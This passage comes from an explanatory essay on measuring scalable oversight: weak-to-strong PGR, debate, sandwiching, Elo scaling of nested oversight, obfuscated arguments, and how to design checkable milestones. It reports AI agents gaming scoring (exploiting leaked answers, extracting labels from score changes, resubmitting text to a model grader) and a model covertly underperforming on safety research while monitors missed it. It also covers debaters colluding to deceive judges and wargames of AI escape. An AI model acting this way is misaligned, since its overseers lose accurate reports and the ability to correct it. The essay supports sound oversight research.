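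Sonnet's unaided preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels, an explanation that also fits how EM posterior works. When the strong model gives each reply a probability of 50%, Bayes' rule leaves the supervisor's label as the only evidence about which is better. Wen and colleagues had asked Sonnet only for an immediate choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first might have drawn out more of what it knew. The trial therefore gives little reason to expect the chat result to carry over to production, but it doesn't rule out the approach working there.

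### Agents that exploit the scoring

Some agents raised their PGR without improving supervision. They found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, ran programs to see whether they worked instead of having the student judge them, and used changes in their score to work out the correct labels. Some also trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the copy that happened to score best, and built the next version from it.

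Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The researchers had tried to make the tasks resistant to shortcuts but did not foresee any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The agents found so many ways around the mathematics and code tasks that the researchers used only the chat data for the main search. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

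Unlimited scoring had turned the test set into a validation set, and disqualifying entries that break the rules can't undo that. Some shortcuts in the mathematics and code data also worked on questions from other sources. Wen and colleagues advise researchers to let agents work on several kinds of task during the search and to test the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) reports similar behaviour among agents asked to improve language models through further training. The agents knew that they must not train on test data, and most of them looked for other data. But GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly broke the rules on a test of software function calls, with three of the four models it had to improve.

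*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact in which four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results. In one run, an agent decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping that one would score well by chance.

In another run, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post that a language model would grade. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out how the grader behaved and kept submitting the same text to get a better score. Even after the researchers intervened, the agents continued to prioritise the score over the research.

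The most successful of the three runs had a faulty measure. The agents had to train hidden behaviours into a model so that later training would not remove them, and their first attempts already achieved the highest possible score. Since the score could not rise further, they designed harder tests and used them to improve their methods. They did much the same when the researchers repeated the run. This is only one task, but it suggests that agents can do useful research when they have no score to optimise.

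Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had stronger protections. Agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. They never saw the test examples, a monitor checked their code before scoring, and each score was the geometric mean of three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a test they had not optimised. When agents optimised only a single test, the gains did not carry over. The agents also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The monitors flagged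 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly repeated submissions of an unchanged model, and none became a reported result. The protection against side effects was weaker. According to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed a check that could detect only larger drops. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model, but the audit score was also what Sonnet was trying to raise.

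## From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

Even a score that nobody has gamed comes from a task with an answer key. Researchers who want to apply it to a task without one have to argue by analogy, and the argument needs four premises:

1. Future supervisors will make the kinds of mistake that weak models or non-experts make in the experiments.
2. The stronger system will try to do the task.
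3. The stronger system will be ahead of its supervisor by about as much as in the experiments.
4. Somebody will be able to tell whether the method has worked.

If all four hold, a method that did well on proxy tasks will probably do well on the tasks they stand in for. If any one fails, the method may still work, but its score on the proxy tasks is no longer good evidence that it will.

### Mistakes that a model can predict

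A model trained on a fallible person's labels can learn to give either the correct answer or the answer that person would give. Suppose a rater marks 1,000 answers, 900 of them correctly. A model that always gives the correct verdict matches 900 labels, while a model that perfectly predicts the rater matches all 1,000. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours predicting the rater if the model can.

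Burns and colleagues call this difficulty imitation saliency. A feature is salient if the model already represents it prominently, so a little training is enough to bring it out. Human behaviour is likely to be salient to future models, while today's strong students may avoid copying a small model's mistakes only because they can't predict those mistakes.

In OpenAI's two tests with easily imitated errors, students improved little or not at all on their supervisors. Both tests are artificial. Human supervision probably lies somewhere between them and the ordinary experiments, but nobody knows where.

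Researchers could measure how well a strong model predicts its supervisor's mistakes on questions with known answers. If it predicts human mistakes much better than it predicts a small model's, PGRs measured with small models overstate how well human supervision would work. Burns and colleagues also suggest collecting weak labels from third-graders, because children make human mistakes and adults can still check the answers.

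A protocol that fails with a weak model as judge may still work with people. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading a debate, while three small open models became less accurate.

### Systems that hold back

Most oversight experiments use systems with no apparent reason to do badly. The students in weak-to-strong experiments are text predictors with a little extra training, and the assistants in sandwiching experiments are chat models trained to help. Debaters argue for falsehoods only because the experimenters tell them to.

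OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

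The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The finding is therefore weak evidence of a wider hostile plan. But a supervisor who sees only the finished work can't tell whether the model objected to the task or found it hard. Without the matched version, anyone would have taken 10% to be the best the model could do.

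A model that holds back can distort a measure of oversight in either direction. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a student trained on its labels scores 72%. The strong model could reach 90% after training on correct labels, but it holds back and reaches 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60, when it should be 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40. If the model held back only as the student, PGR would be too low. More training may not remove the problem, because the gap in GPT-6 Astra's work grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

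Laboratories also want to use AI agents for oversight research, as Anthropic did to search for a higher PGR. A model that does this safety research badly without being noticed could lead a laboratory to abandon a good method.

Debate offers some protection because a debater can win by exposing what its opponent has left out, but not if both debaters hold back. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. To test for such problems, experimenters could secretly tell an assistant to do poor work in some sandwiching sessions and see whether the participants notice. Google DeepMind tried something related by telling a solver to give wrong answers during debate training, but training easily overrode the instruction.

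### Oversight at larger gaps

Engels and colleagues also studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or defeat an opponent. Every overseer played every opponent, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's probability of winning is

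1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. In each game, a model has one rating as overseer and another as opponent. The researchers compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies.

| Game | What the overseer does | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Success at a gap of 400 general points |
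|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden killer | Rises | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges which debater is right | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Looks for a hidden malicious function in a program | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Rises | Stays almost flat | 9.4% |

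The debate row is for TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar curves, but on a fourth neither rating changed much. The debate game follows the earlier Google DeepMind experiments. The judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, so even 51.7% is a poor result.

The success rates are calculated for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. That stronger model then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed.

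Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. An opponent with 500 more points of general ability then leads by 300. The formula gives these results:

| Number of steps | Overseer's position at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
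| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |

A chain of two oversight steps works best here, but it still fails more than 80% of the time. Engels and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where American rules require fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. They calculate that oversight succeeds even less often against stronger systems.

These calculations assume that the overseer's and the opponent's ratings continue in straight lines beyond the models tested, although the researchers expect the lines to flatten once a model plays as well as anyone can. They also assume that a model is fully trustworthy once its overseer has won a game against it, and that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. The general ratings may partly reflect which replies people like rather than how capable a model is.

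The games are also much simpler than real oversight. Many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. In the wargames, a language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI system has escaped, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out.

The steep line for backdoor code is also less alarming than it looks, because more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. Once nearly all of a model's backdoors work, further increases in capability may do little to improve its results.

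The slopes are therefore more useful than the percentages. They give developers a reason to prefer forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. The slopes still vary with the task, as they did in weak-to-strong training, where larger students recovered more of the gap on language tests and less on chess.

Geoffrey Irving, who co-proposed debate and is now chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, expects a more sudden change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that oversight could behave very differently once people can no longer follow systems' work, and that there are no data from beyond that point. In Go, for example, a program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns moves that work against that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. If a human judge is the fixed opponent, a trend measured before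 the model surpasses the judge can't be used to predict what happens afterwards.

### When experts are no longer the reference

In a sandwiching experiment, experts check the result because they know more than the model. Theoretical physics shows how quickly experts can lose that advantage. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access and other tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Without web access, it scored 92%.

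Several of the model's answers at first counted as wrong because they did not match the experts' solutions. The answers were right, and the experts had made mistakes. If the researchers had treated expert performance as the ceiling, they would have recorded these correct answers as the model's failures.

Encouragingly, the experts could still recognise the correct answer once the disagreement led someone to look again. People can sometimes check work they could not have done, or had done wrongly. But an answer key usually gets this second look only where a capable model disagrees with it. If the model and the expert make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to check. Shared mistakes are more likely when experts use AI to prepare the key, and some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* used AI tools on their problems.

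The researchers had also made checking as easy as they could. They turned symbolic answers into numbers, because the same formula can take many equivalent forms and a language model marking them would have introduced errors. After the final runs, they still found that two questions had not fully specified their conventions, and they adjusted the marking to allow for this.

The problems extended known results using known methods. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to construct theories and decide which questions to ask, and that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field on their own. When a model proposes a research programme or judges whether a theory is promising, it produces no number to compare with an answer key. Experts can still give opinions on such work, but their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than a match with an answer key.

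Researchers can run sandwiching experiments on a weaker model that experts still outperform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, scored only 54% on the physics problems. But experiments on a model that makes many mistakes experts can see provide less evidence about a model that makes few mistakes, which experts may miss. Researchers can instead use a reference that doesn't depend on experts, such as a computer-checked proof or a program's hidden tests, but this limits research to work that a machine can already verify.

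### The theoretical case for debate

Theory can address systems that don't exist yet, so it might support a claim about debate that no experiment could. Irving, Christiano and Amodei gave a theoretical argument in their original proposal for debate. Suppose a claim rests on two smaller claims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level then has about a million claims, far too many for a judge to check. In a debate, the critic picks the branch it thinks is wrong at each level, so the judge has to check only one of the million.

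They proved that a judge with limited time can settle a much larger class of questions through debate than by checking a single system's argument. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could require unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version for debaters with limited computing power.

#### Obfuscated arguments

In experiments with people at OpenAI, Beth Barnes found a weakness in debates between limited debaters. The participants debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the context. Barnes repeatedly found ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop them, but rule changes could not stop one of them. A dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake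 somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who really knew of a mistake would be able to point to it.

This is an obfuscated argument. The critic can't pick out the flawed branch because it doesn't know which one is flawed. Irving thinks any scalable oversight method could have the same problem, because a system may be good at finding evidence for a conclusion and bad at finding the evidence that defeats it. In an online comment, Irving adds that later oversight experiments have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Good judge accuracy in those experiments is therefore only weak evidence that the methods avoid this problem.

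Current models also can't sustain a long argument, and short debates leave less room to hide a mistake. According to Irving, models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, whereas people can debate for hours.

#### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to reduce the problem. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and a second, the estimator, assigns each a probability without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

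Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the mistake.

But it could do the same to an argument with 100 correct steps. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities change slightly. A chain of 100 steps is unstable, because raising each probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all the steps are right from 37% to 90%. Several independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion are more stable. The prover must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. It is not known whether most important questions have arguments like this. Irving told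 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

#### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) sets out what debate would need to ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. The requirements include a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and exploration guarantees, which are assurances that the model has tried enough strategies during training that it can't hide its best ones. Judge accuracy on existing tasks provides some evidence about debate itself and human input, but hardly any about obfuscated arguments or exploration guarantees.

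Good human input is hard to guarantee because people make systematic mistakes. If a judge's mistakes are random, honest debaters still win more often over many debates, so training still favours honesty. But if a judge always prefers the more technical argument, debaters can learn to exploit that preference. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest juries with diverse members as a remedy.

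A jury helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if they all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested juries of three to seven language models and found no significant improvement in accuracy, even as the juries grew. In discussions among similar judges, minority members who started with the correct belief abandoned it more often than mistaken minority members adopted it, even though the correct members were more confident. This pattern reversed in diverse panels, which supports diversity, although the panels did not become significantly more accurate overall.

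### How much proxy results count for

Burns and colleagues call their results "highly encouraging". Their experiment pairs a weak supervisor with a stronger system, which they say removes one important difference between earlier research and the real problem. They expect more realistic experiments to remove other differences and add to the evidence. They also don't need weak supervision to work on every task. If it worked reliably on a few key tasks, developers could use it to train superhuman reward models or safety classifiers, and use those to supervise everything else.

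In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote that research, describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models "aren't really superhuman yet".

Irving accepts evidence from proxies on stricter conditions. A small experiment is useful if it deliberately includes an obstacle that researchers expect to meet with superhuman systems, and shows that one method overcomes it while another fails. Ideally, a proof in a simplified mathematical model would explain why the methods differ. Barnes's experiments did the first part by revealing an obstacle that later benchmarks have not tested. Irving thinks the laboratories' mixture of methods could work but knows of no strong argument that it will.

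Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more doubtful about the evidence so far. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that overseeing more capable systems is hard because "you have no way of obtaining ground truth", and that researchers have not really encountered this problem yet. A model's help can be useful with long transcripts, but people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly. Good results with current models therefore come from the easy version of the problem.

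Hubinger still accepts some proxies and recommends experiments with model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can check whether a method finds or prevents it. Hubinger expects the strongest evidence for a future training method to come from careful tests of this kind. Irving's position is similar, since both want experiments built around the hard part of the problem.

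Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about alignment, disagrees more fundamentally. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, he said that aligning superintelligent systems is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim concerns institutions as well as methods, so a high score for an oversight method could not refute it. A working method would still need an organisation able to use it properly, at the first attempt and under commercial pressure.

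Paul Christiano, who also helped propose debate, takes a position between these. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether present experiments include the obstacles that will matter. Another high PGR on a familiar language test should change few minds, because such tests leave out predictable human mistakes and deliberate underperformance by models. A test that includes them would provide better evidence, even if the score were lower. Researchers can also test their extrapolations by fitting a curve to results from weaker models, publishing a prediction for a much stronger one and then running the experiment. Repeated success would make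 the next prediction more credible, though it could not rule out the sudden change that Irving expects once people can no longer follow the work.

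## Stating a milestone that can be checked

A prediction published before an experiment is useful only if people can agree afterwards whether it came true. A team could meet the milestone "Our method will reach a PGR of 0.9" on a task where the floor is 70% and the ceiling is 72%. A student that scored 71.8% would pass, but on a test of 500 questions that score could easily be luck. The people drafting a milestone therefore have to specify much more than the target before anyone runs a scored experiment.

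### Tasks, models and participants

The description of a task should give the source and number of the questions, the share of proposed answers that are right, and the form in which models must answer, which can decide the result. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a large Llama model on a smaller one's solutions to school mathematics problems. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the small model scored 74.8% and the large model 75.2%, so PGR was slightly positive. When they gave only final answers, the small model scored 14.6% and the large model 13.6%, so PGR was slightly negative.

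The milestone should name exact model versions and set the amount of training. In their debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues quartered the learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Debate therefore took longer to reach its best accuracy, and a short training limit could have hidden debate's advantage.

The drafters need to state how many people will take part, how they will recruit and screen them, how long each person has per question, and whether participants may search the web or use other AI tools.

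### The floor

When Kenton and colleagues report that debate training, at 74.7%, recovered 45% of the gap, their floor is the 72.6% reached with the judge alone and their ceiling is the 77.3% reached with correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The judge model itself solved 66.7% of the problems. With that score as the floor, the same experiment gives

debate: (74.7 − 66.7) ÷ (77.3 − 66.7) = 0.76

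judge alone: (72.6 − 66.7) ÷ (77.3 − 66.7) = 0.56

These last two figures do not appear in the paper. They are a new calculation from its published accuracies.

Both floors are defensible. The lower one is the supervisor's own score, as in the original definition of PGR, and shows how far the trained model surpassed its supervisor. But more than half of the gap above that floor closes without any debate. The higher floor shows what debate adds to a method developers already have. A team that wants credit for a new technique should use the higher floor and publish the raw accuracies so that readers can also calculate PGR from the lower one.

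For all three measures, the floor should be the best score available without the new technique. In a sandwiching experiment, that is the higher of the people's score alone and the model's score alone. In weak-to-strong training, it is the higher of the supervisor's score and the strong model's score before it sees any weak labels. In debate, it is the higher of the judge's score alone and the judge's score after open consultancy, where the AI system chooses which answer to defend.

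The drafters also have to say how hard the team will try to improve the baseline. Shi, Cheng and colleagues found that their small Llama model did worse than expected, so they added a worked example to its prompt. That was fair, but another team could have kept the original prompt and reported a larger gain. A milestone can prevent this by allowing, say, three prompts for the baseline and using whichever does best on a separate set of questions.

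### The ceiling, and PGR above 1

A PGR above 1 means that a model scored higher when trained on a weaker model's labels than when trained on correct answers. This can happen because the ceiling is only the score from one training procedure, and a better procedure might have produced a higher one.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues reported several such results. In one experiment, the supervisor was a DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters and the student a DeepSeek model with 67 billion. They trained the student in two stages:

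1. The supervisor answered each training question ten times. The researchers kept the questions on which enough of its answers agreed and trained the student on those solutions.
2. The trained student answered the discarded questions. The researchers again kept the consistent answers, added them to the first set and trained a fresh copy of the student on everything.

The ceiling was the same large model after training on the correct solutions to about 6,000 questions. The researchers first tested all three models on 500 competition-style problems and then on 5,000.

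| Test | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 problems | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 1.27 |
| 5,000 problems | 9.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 1.07 |

On the larger test, the student's lead over the ceiling shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8. The 1.27 was also the highest of 20 results on the smaller test, each of which used a different rule for how consistent the answers had to be. Their median was 0.96.

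The ceiling was probably too low as well. The student learned from model-written solutions filtered for consistency, while the ceiling model learned from the dataset's own solutions. A model may learn more from worked solutions in a style close to its own. The ceiling also seems low in the results with Llama models on easier problems, where a 70-billion-parameter model trained on correct solutions scored only 5.6 points more than the 8-billion-parameter supervisor, and the student's PGR was 1.2. If better training on correct answers had raised the DeepSeek ceiling from 19.6% to 25%, the student's 21.8% would have given a PGR of 0.76.

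To set a fair ceiling, researchers should give the ceiling model every advantage the student gets, plus correct labels. If the student trains on solutions written by models, the ceiling model can write several solutions to each question and train on those that reach the right answer. Both models should train on the same questions, since Kenton and colleagues found that their ceiling fell when they used only a fifth of the training problems.

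The milestone should also include a rule for cases where the student still scores above the ceiling. A sensible rule is to cap the result at 1 and require the team to look for a better ceiling. Sometimes the supervisor knows things that the strong model can't learn from the correct labels alone, but researchers should rule out a weak ceiling before they claim this.

### The metric and its uncertainty

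Most milestones cover several tasks, so the drafters must decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a method recovers 10 points of a 20-point gap on one task and 2 points of a 1-point gap on another. The PGRs are 0.5 and 2.0, which average 1.25. Dividing the total points recovered by the total gap instead gives 12 ÷ 21, or 0.57. The average makes it look as if the method closed the whole gap, because the 1-point gap counts as much as the 20-point gap. A very low PGR can distort the average just as much in the other direction, and EleutherAI left some extremely low PGRs off the scale of one of its graphs. Requiring a pass on every task is the safest option.

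Small gaps also magnify random error. Let s be the student's score, w the floor and c the ceiling. If one of these scores is a point too high, PGR changes as follows:

- **Student:** it rises by 1 ÷ (c − w).
- **Ceiling:** it falls by about PGR ÷ (c − w).
- **Floor:** it falls by about (1 − PGR) ÷ (c − w).

If the three errors are independent, their squares add up. With σ for the standard error of each score, the standard error of PGR is approximately

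√(σₛ² + PGR² × σ_c² + (1 − PGR)² × σ_w²) ÷ (c − w)

The gap is in the denominator, so halving it doubles the error. For a PGR of 0.45 and a standard error of one point on each score, the results are:

| Gap between floor and ceiling | Standard error of PGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.25 | −0.03 to 0.93 |
| 10 points | 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.69 |
| 30 points | 0.04 | 0.37 to 0.53 |

With the 5-point gap, the experiment could not distinguish a useless method from an excellent one. Adding questions would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. To bring the standard error of PGR down to 0.05, researchers would need about 1,300 questions if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 90%, but about 45,000 if the floor were 72.5% and the ceiling 77.5%.

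For the DeepSeek results, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.36 for the PGR of 1.27 and about 0.08 for the PGR of 1.07, so neither is clearly above 1. Shi, Cheng and colleagues also tested a pair of Qwen models on recognising paraphrases, where the gap was only 2.75 points. A stricter filter lowered the student's accuracy by about half a point, which reduced PGR from 0.38 to 0.18.

The formula becomes unreliable when the gap is not much larger than its own error, and the three errors are rarely independent because the models usually answer the same questions. Researchers can allow for this by resampling. They draw a new set of questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, then recalculate all three scores and the PGR, and do this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It leaves out variation between training runs, so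 each score should come from several runs.

### The threshold

A milestone that sets a target only for the estimate favors small, noisy experiments, because they more often reach the target by luck. The drafters can avoid this by applying the threshold to the lower end of the confidence interval. A team then has a reason to narrow the interval by using more questions and a larger performance gap.

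The milestone also has to specify how to treat an inconclusive result. If the target is a PGR above 0.5 and the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8, the method may well meet the target, but the team has not shown that it does. The simplest rule is to count any result short of a pass as a miss. The team can still report that the result was inconclusive and plan a larger experiment.

### Scored attempts and sealed tests

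If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a team that tries ten such methods has about a 40% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the results are independent. A milestone should therefore allow only one scored attempt or set a stricter threshold as the number of attempts increases. With ten attempts, any one of them would count as a pass only at the 0.5% level.

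Teams still need feedback while they work, so they should have a separate development set they can use as often as they like. The scorer should keep the final test hidden and return only the final result, because some agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues used changes in their score to extract answers.

The rule for when to stop training is part of the attempt to reach a milestone, so the milestone should either fix the number of training steps or give a stopping rule that doesn't use the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues instead compared accuracy around each run's peak, which they identified using the correct answers.

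Sealed questions should be new, and at least some should come from a subject that the team did not use in development. Before the experiment, the scorer can publish a cryptographic hash of the test file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the questions. After one use, the test becomes a development set, so the next milestone needs a new test.

### Who does the scoring

A person or organisation with no stake in the result should hold the answers, run the scoring program and check that the team kept to the agreed models and training budget. If people have to mark the work, they shouldn't know which method produced it.

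The scorer also needs a procedure for disputed answers, because the answer key may be wrong. If experts re-examine only the cases where the new method lost a point, its score can only go up. They should review each disputed question for all methods at once, before they know how a correction would affect the comparison.

A milestone is harder to score when it tests ordinary human judgment. EleutherAI points out that even if a model happens to learn what its supervisors intended, somebody has to verify this with a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision. That signal could be the verdict of a panel of specialists given several days per question, a computer-checked proof or hidden tests for a program. If nobody can name such a signal, the task is not ready for a numerical milestone.

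### A sandwiching milestone

A poor version would be: "People with our assistant will answer 75% of contract-law questions correctly." If the assistant alone scores 76%, the team could pass although its participants did worse than someone who copied every answer. A better version is:

> By 31 December 2027, 250 adults with no legal training will use assistant A to answer 1,000 unpublished contract-law questions. Each person will answer 20 questions, with ten minutes for each. Their accuracy will be at least 5 percentage points above the higher of two baselines: the accuracy of 250 similar adults without the assistant, and the accuracy of the assistant alone with the best of three prompts. The lower end of the 95% interval for this gain will be above zero.

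If people alone scored 55%, the assistant alone 73% and people with the assistant 75%, the milestone would not be met, even though the assistant raised people's accuracy by 20 points. A gain of 6 points with an interval from −1 to 13 would not meet it either.

The experiment also has to be a real case of sandwiching. In a pilot on other questions, the lawyers who write the answer key should outscore the assistant by at least 10 points. If they don't, the team should choose a harder subject before the trial begins.

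### A PGR milestone

"Reach a PGR of 0.9" leaves the team free to choose an easy task, a low ceiling and the best of many attempts. This version has a lower target but is much harder to meet by accident:

> In a single submission, the method will reach a PGR whose 95% interval lies entirely above 0.5 on each of three sealed tasks, one of them from a subject not used in development. Each task will have 5,000 test questions and a gap of at least 15 points between floor and ceiling. The floor will be the higher of the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's score without weak labels. The ceiling will be the strong model's score after training on correct labels with the same procedure and tuning budget.

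With a 15-point gap and 5,000 questions, the standard error of the PGR would be about 0.05, so a method would need a PGR of about 0.6 on every task to pass. Variation between training runs would raise the required PGR slightly. A method with PGRs of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 on three tasks would fail despite averaging 0.75, because a developer could not know in advance which of these a new task would resemble.

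### A debate milestone

"Debate will raise judge accuracy to 85%" has a simple loophole. If 85% of the proposed answers are right, a judge can approve all of them and pass. The statement also omits whether anyone has trained the debaters to win, which is when judges are most likely to be fooled. A better version is:

> Model S will train for 5,000 steps to convince a weaker judge, J, while a critic argues against it. An outside scorer will then collect 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong solutions that S has written to new problems. After debate, J will label at least 80% of the solutions correctly and reject at least 75% of the wrong ones. J's accuracy after debate will be at least 5 percentage points higher than when it reads the same solutions alone, and at least 5 percentage points higher than when S defends them without a critic. These results will hold in each of three training runs.

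It would be a failure if accuracy fell from 88% after 2,000 steps to 72% after 5,000, or if the judge scored 80% with a critic and 78% without one. Before starting the training runs, the team should use other problems to check that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, because debate gave little benefit in earlier tests where the critic wasn't better.

### What funders ask for

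Funders of this research require plans and evidence, but their main calls from 2025 and 2026 set no numerical target for scalable oversight. The largest of these efforts devoted to alignment is the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*.

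The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) required applicants to list deliverables with a timeline and to give clear objectives, methods and expected outcomes. The institute pays monthly, after researchers submit reports on their milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. Researchers propose the outcomes, so a grant has a checkable target only if they and the institute agree on one.

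The fund's research agenda is more specific about which tests are needed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of that agenda, requests a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with an obfuscated argument, one whose mistake neither side can locate. It also requests realistic tasks on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse, and a test of research advice that does not simply track general progress in AI. A rising score on these tests would be better evidence of progress in oversight, because a more capable model would not automatically raise it.

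The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme, *AI Forge* (2026), with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of its challenges is how to evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery when they surpass human experts. It calls for better scalable oversight and automated judges, and for ways to test whether those evaluators are reliable. The challenge is posed as a question, with no target score. But DARPA has a long-standing list of eight questions for proposed projects, *The Heilmeier Catechism*, and the last one asks for the "mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success".

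Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, offered grants of up to $5 million or more in 2026. Its agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, includes the question of when weaker supervisors can train stronger systems and where this fails, but again sets no threshold. The organisation's call for proposals lists common reasons for rejection, including vague methods without baselines, benchmarks with no argument that they measure the right thing, and failure to explain what researchers would learn if the project didn't work. A milestone that specifies a floor, a test and the results that would count as failure would address much of this criticism.

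The closest model for a numerical target comes from outside scalable oversight, in a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) offered a single £18 million grant. Applicants had to propose quantitative measures for each of four technical objectives and establish a baseline with off-the-shelf tools. They also had to predict how their own work and general improvements in AI would each change the measures over two years. ARIA would then settle the milestones with the winning team.

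The forecast of general improvement would be especially useful in oversight research. Suppose a judge model scores 70% today and a team promises 80% in two years. If the judge's next version is likely to score 78% without any new method, the team has promised only 2 points of progress beyond that. It could instead promise to beat whatever the newest judge scores without debate at the end of the two years, so that the baseline rises as models improve.
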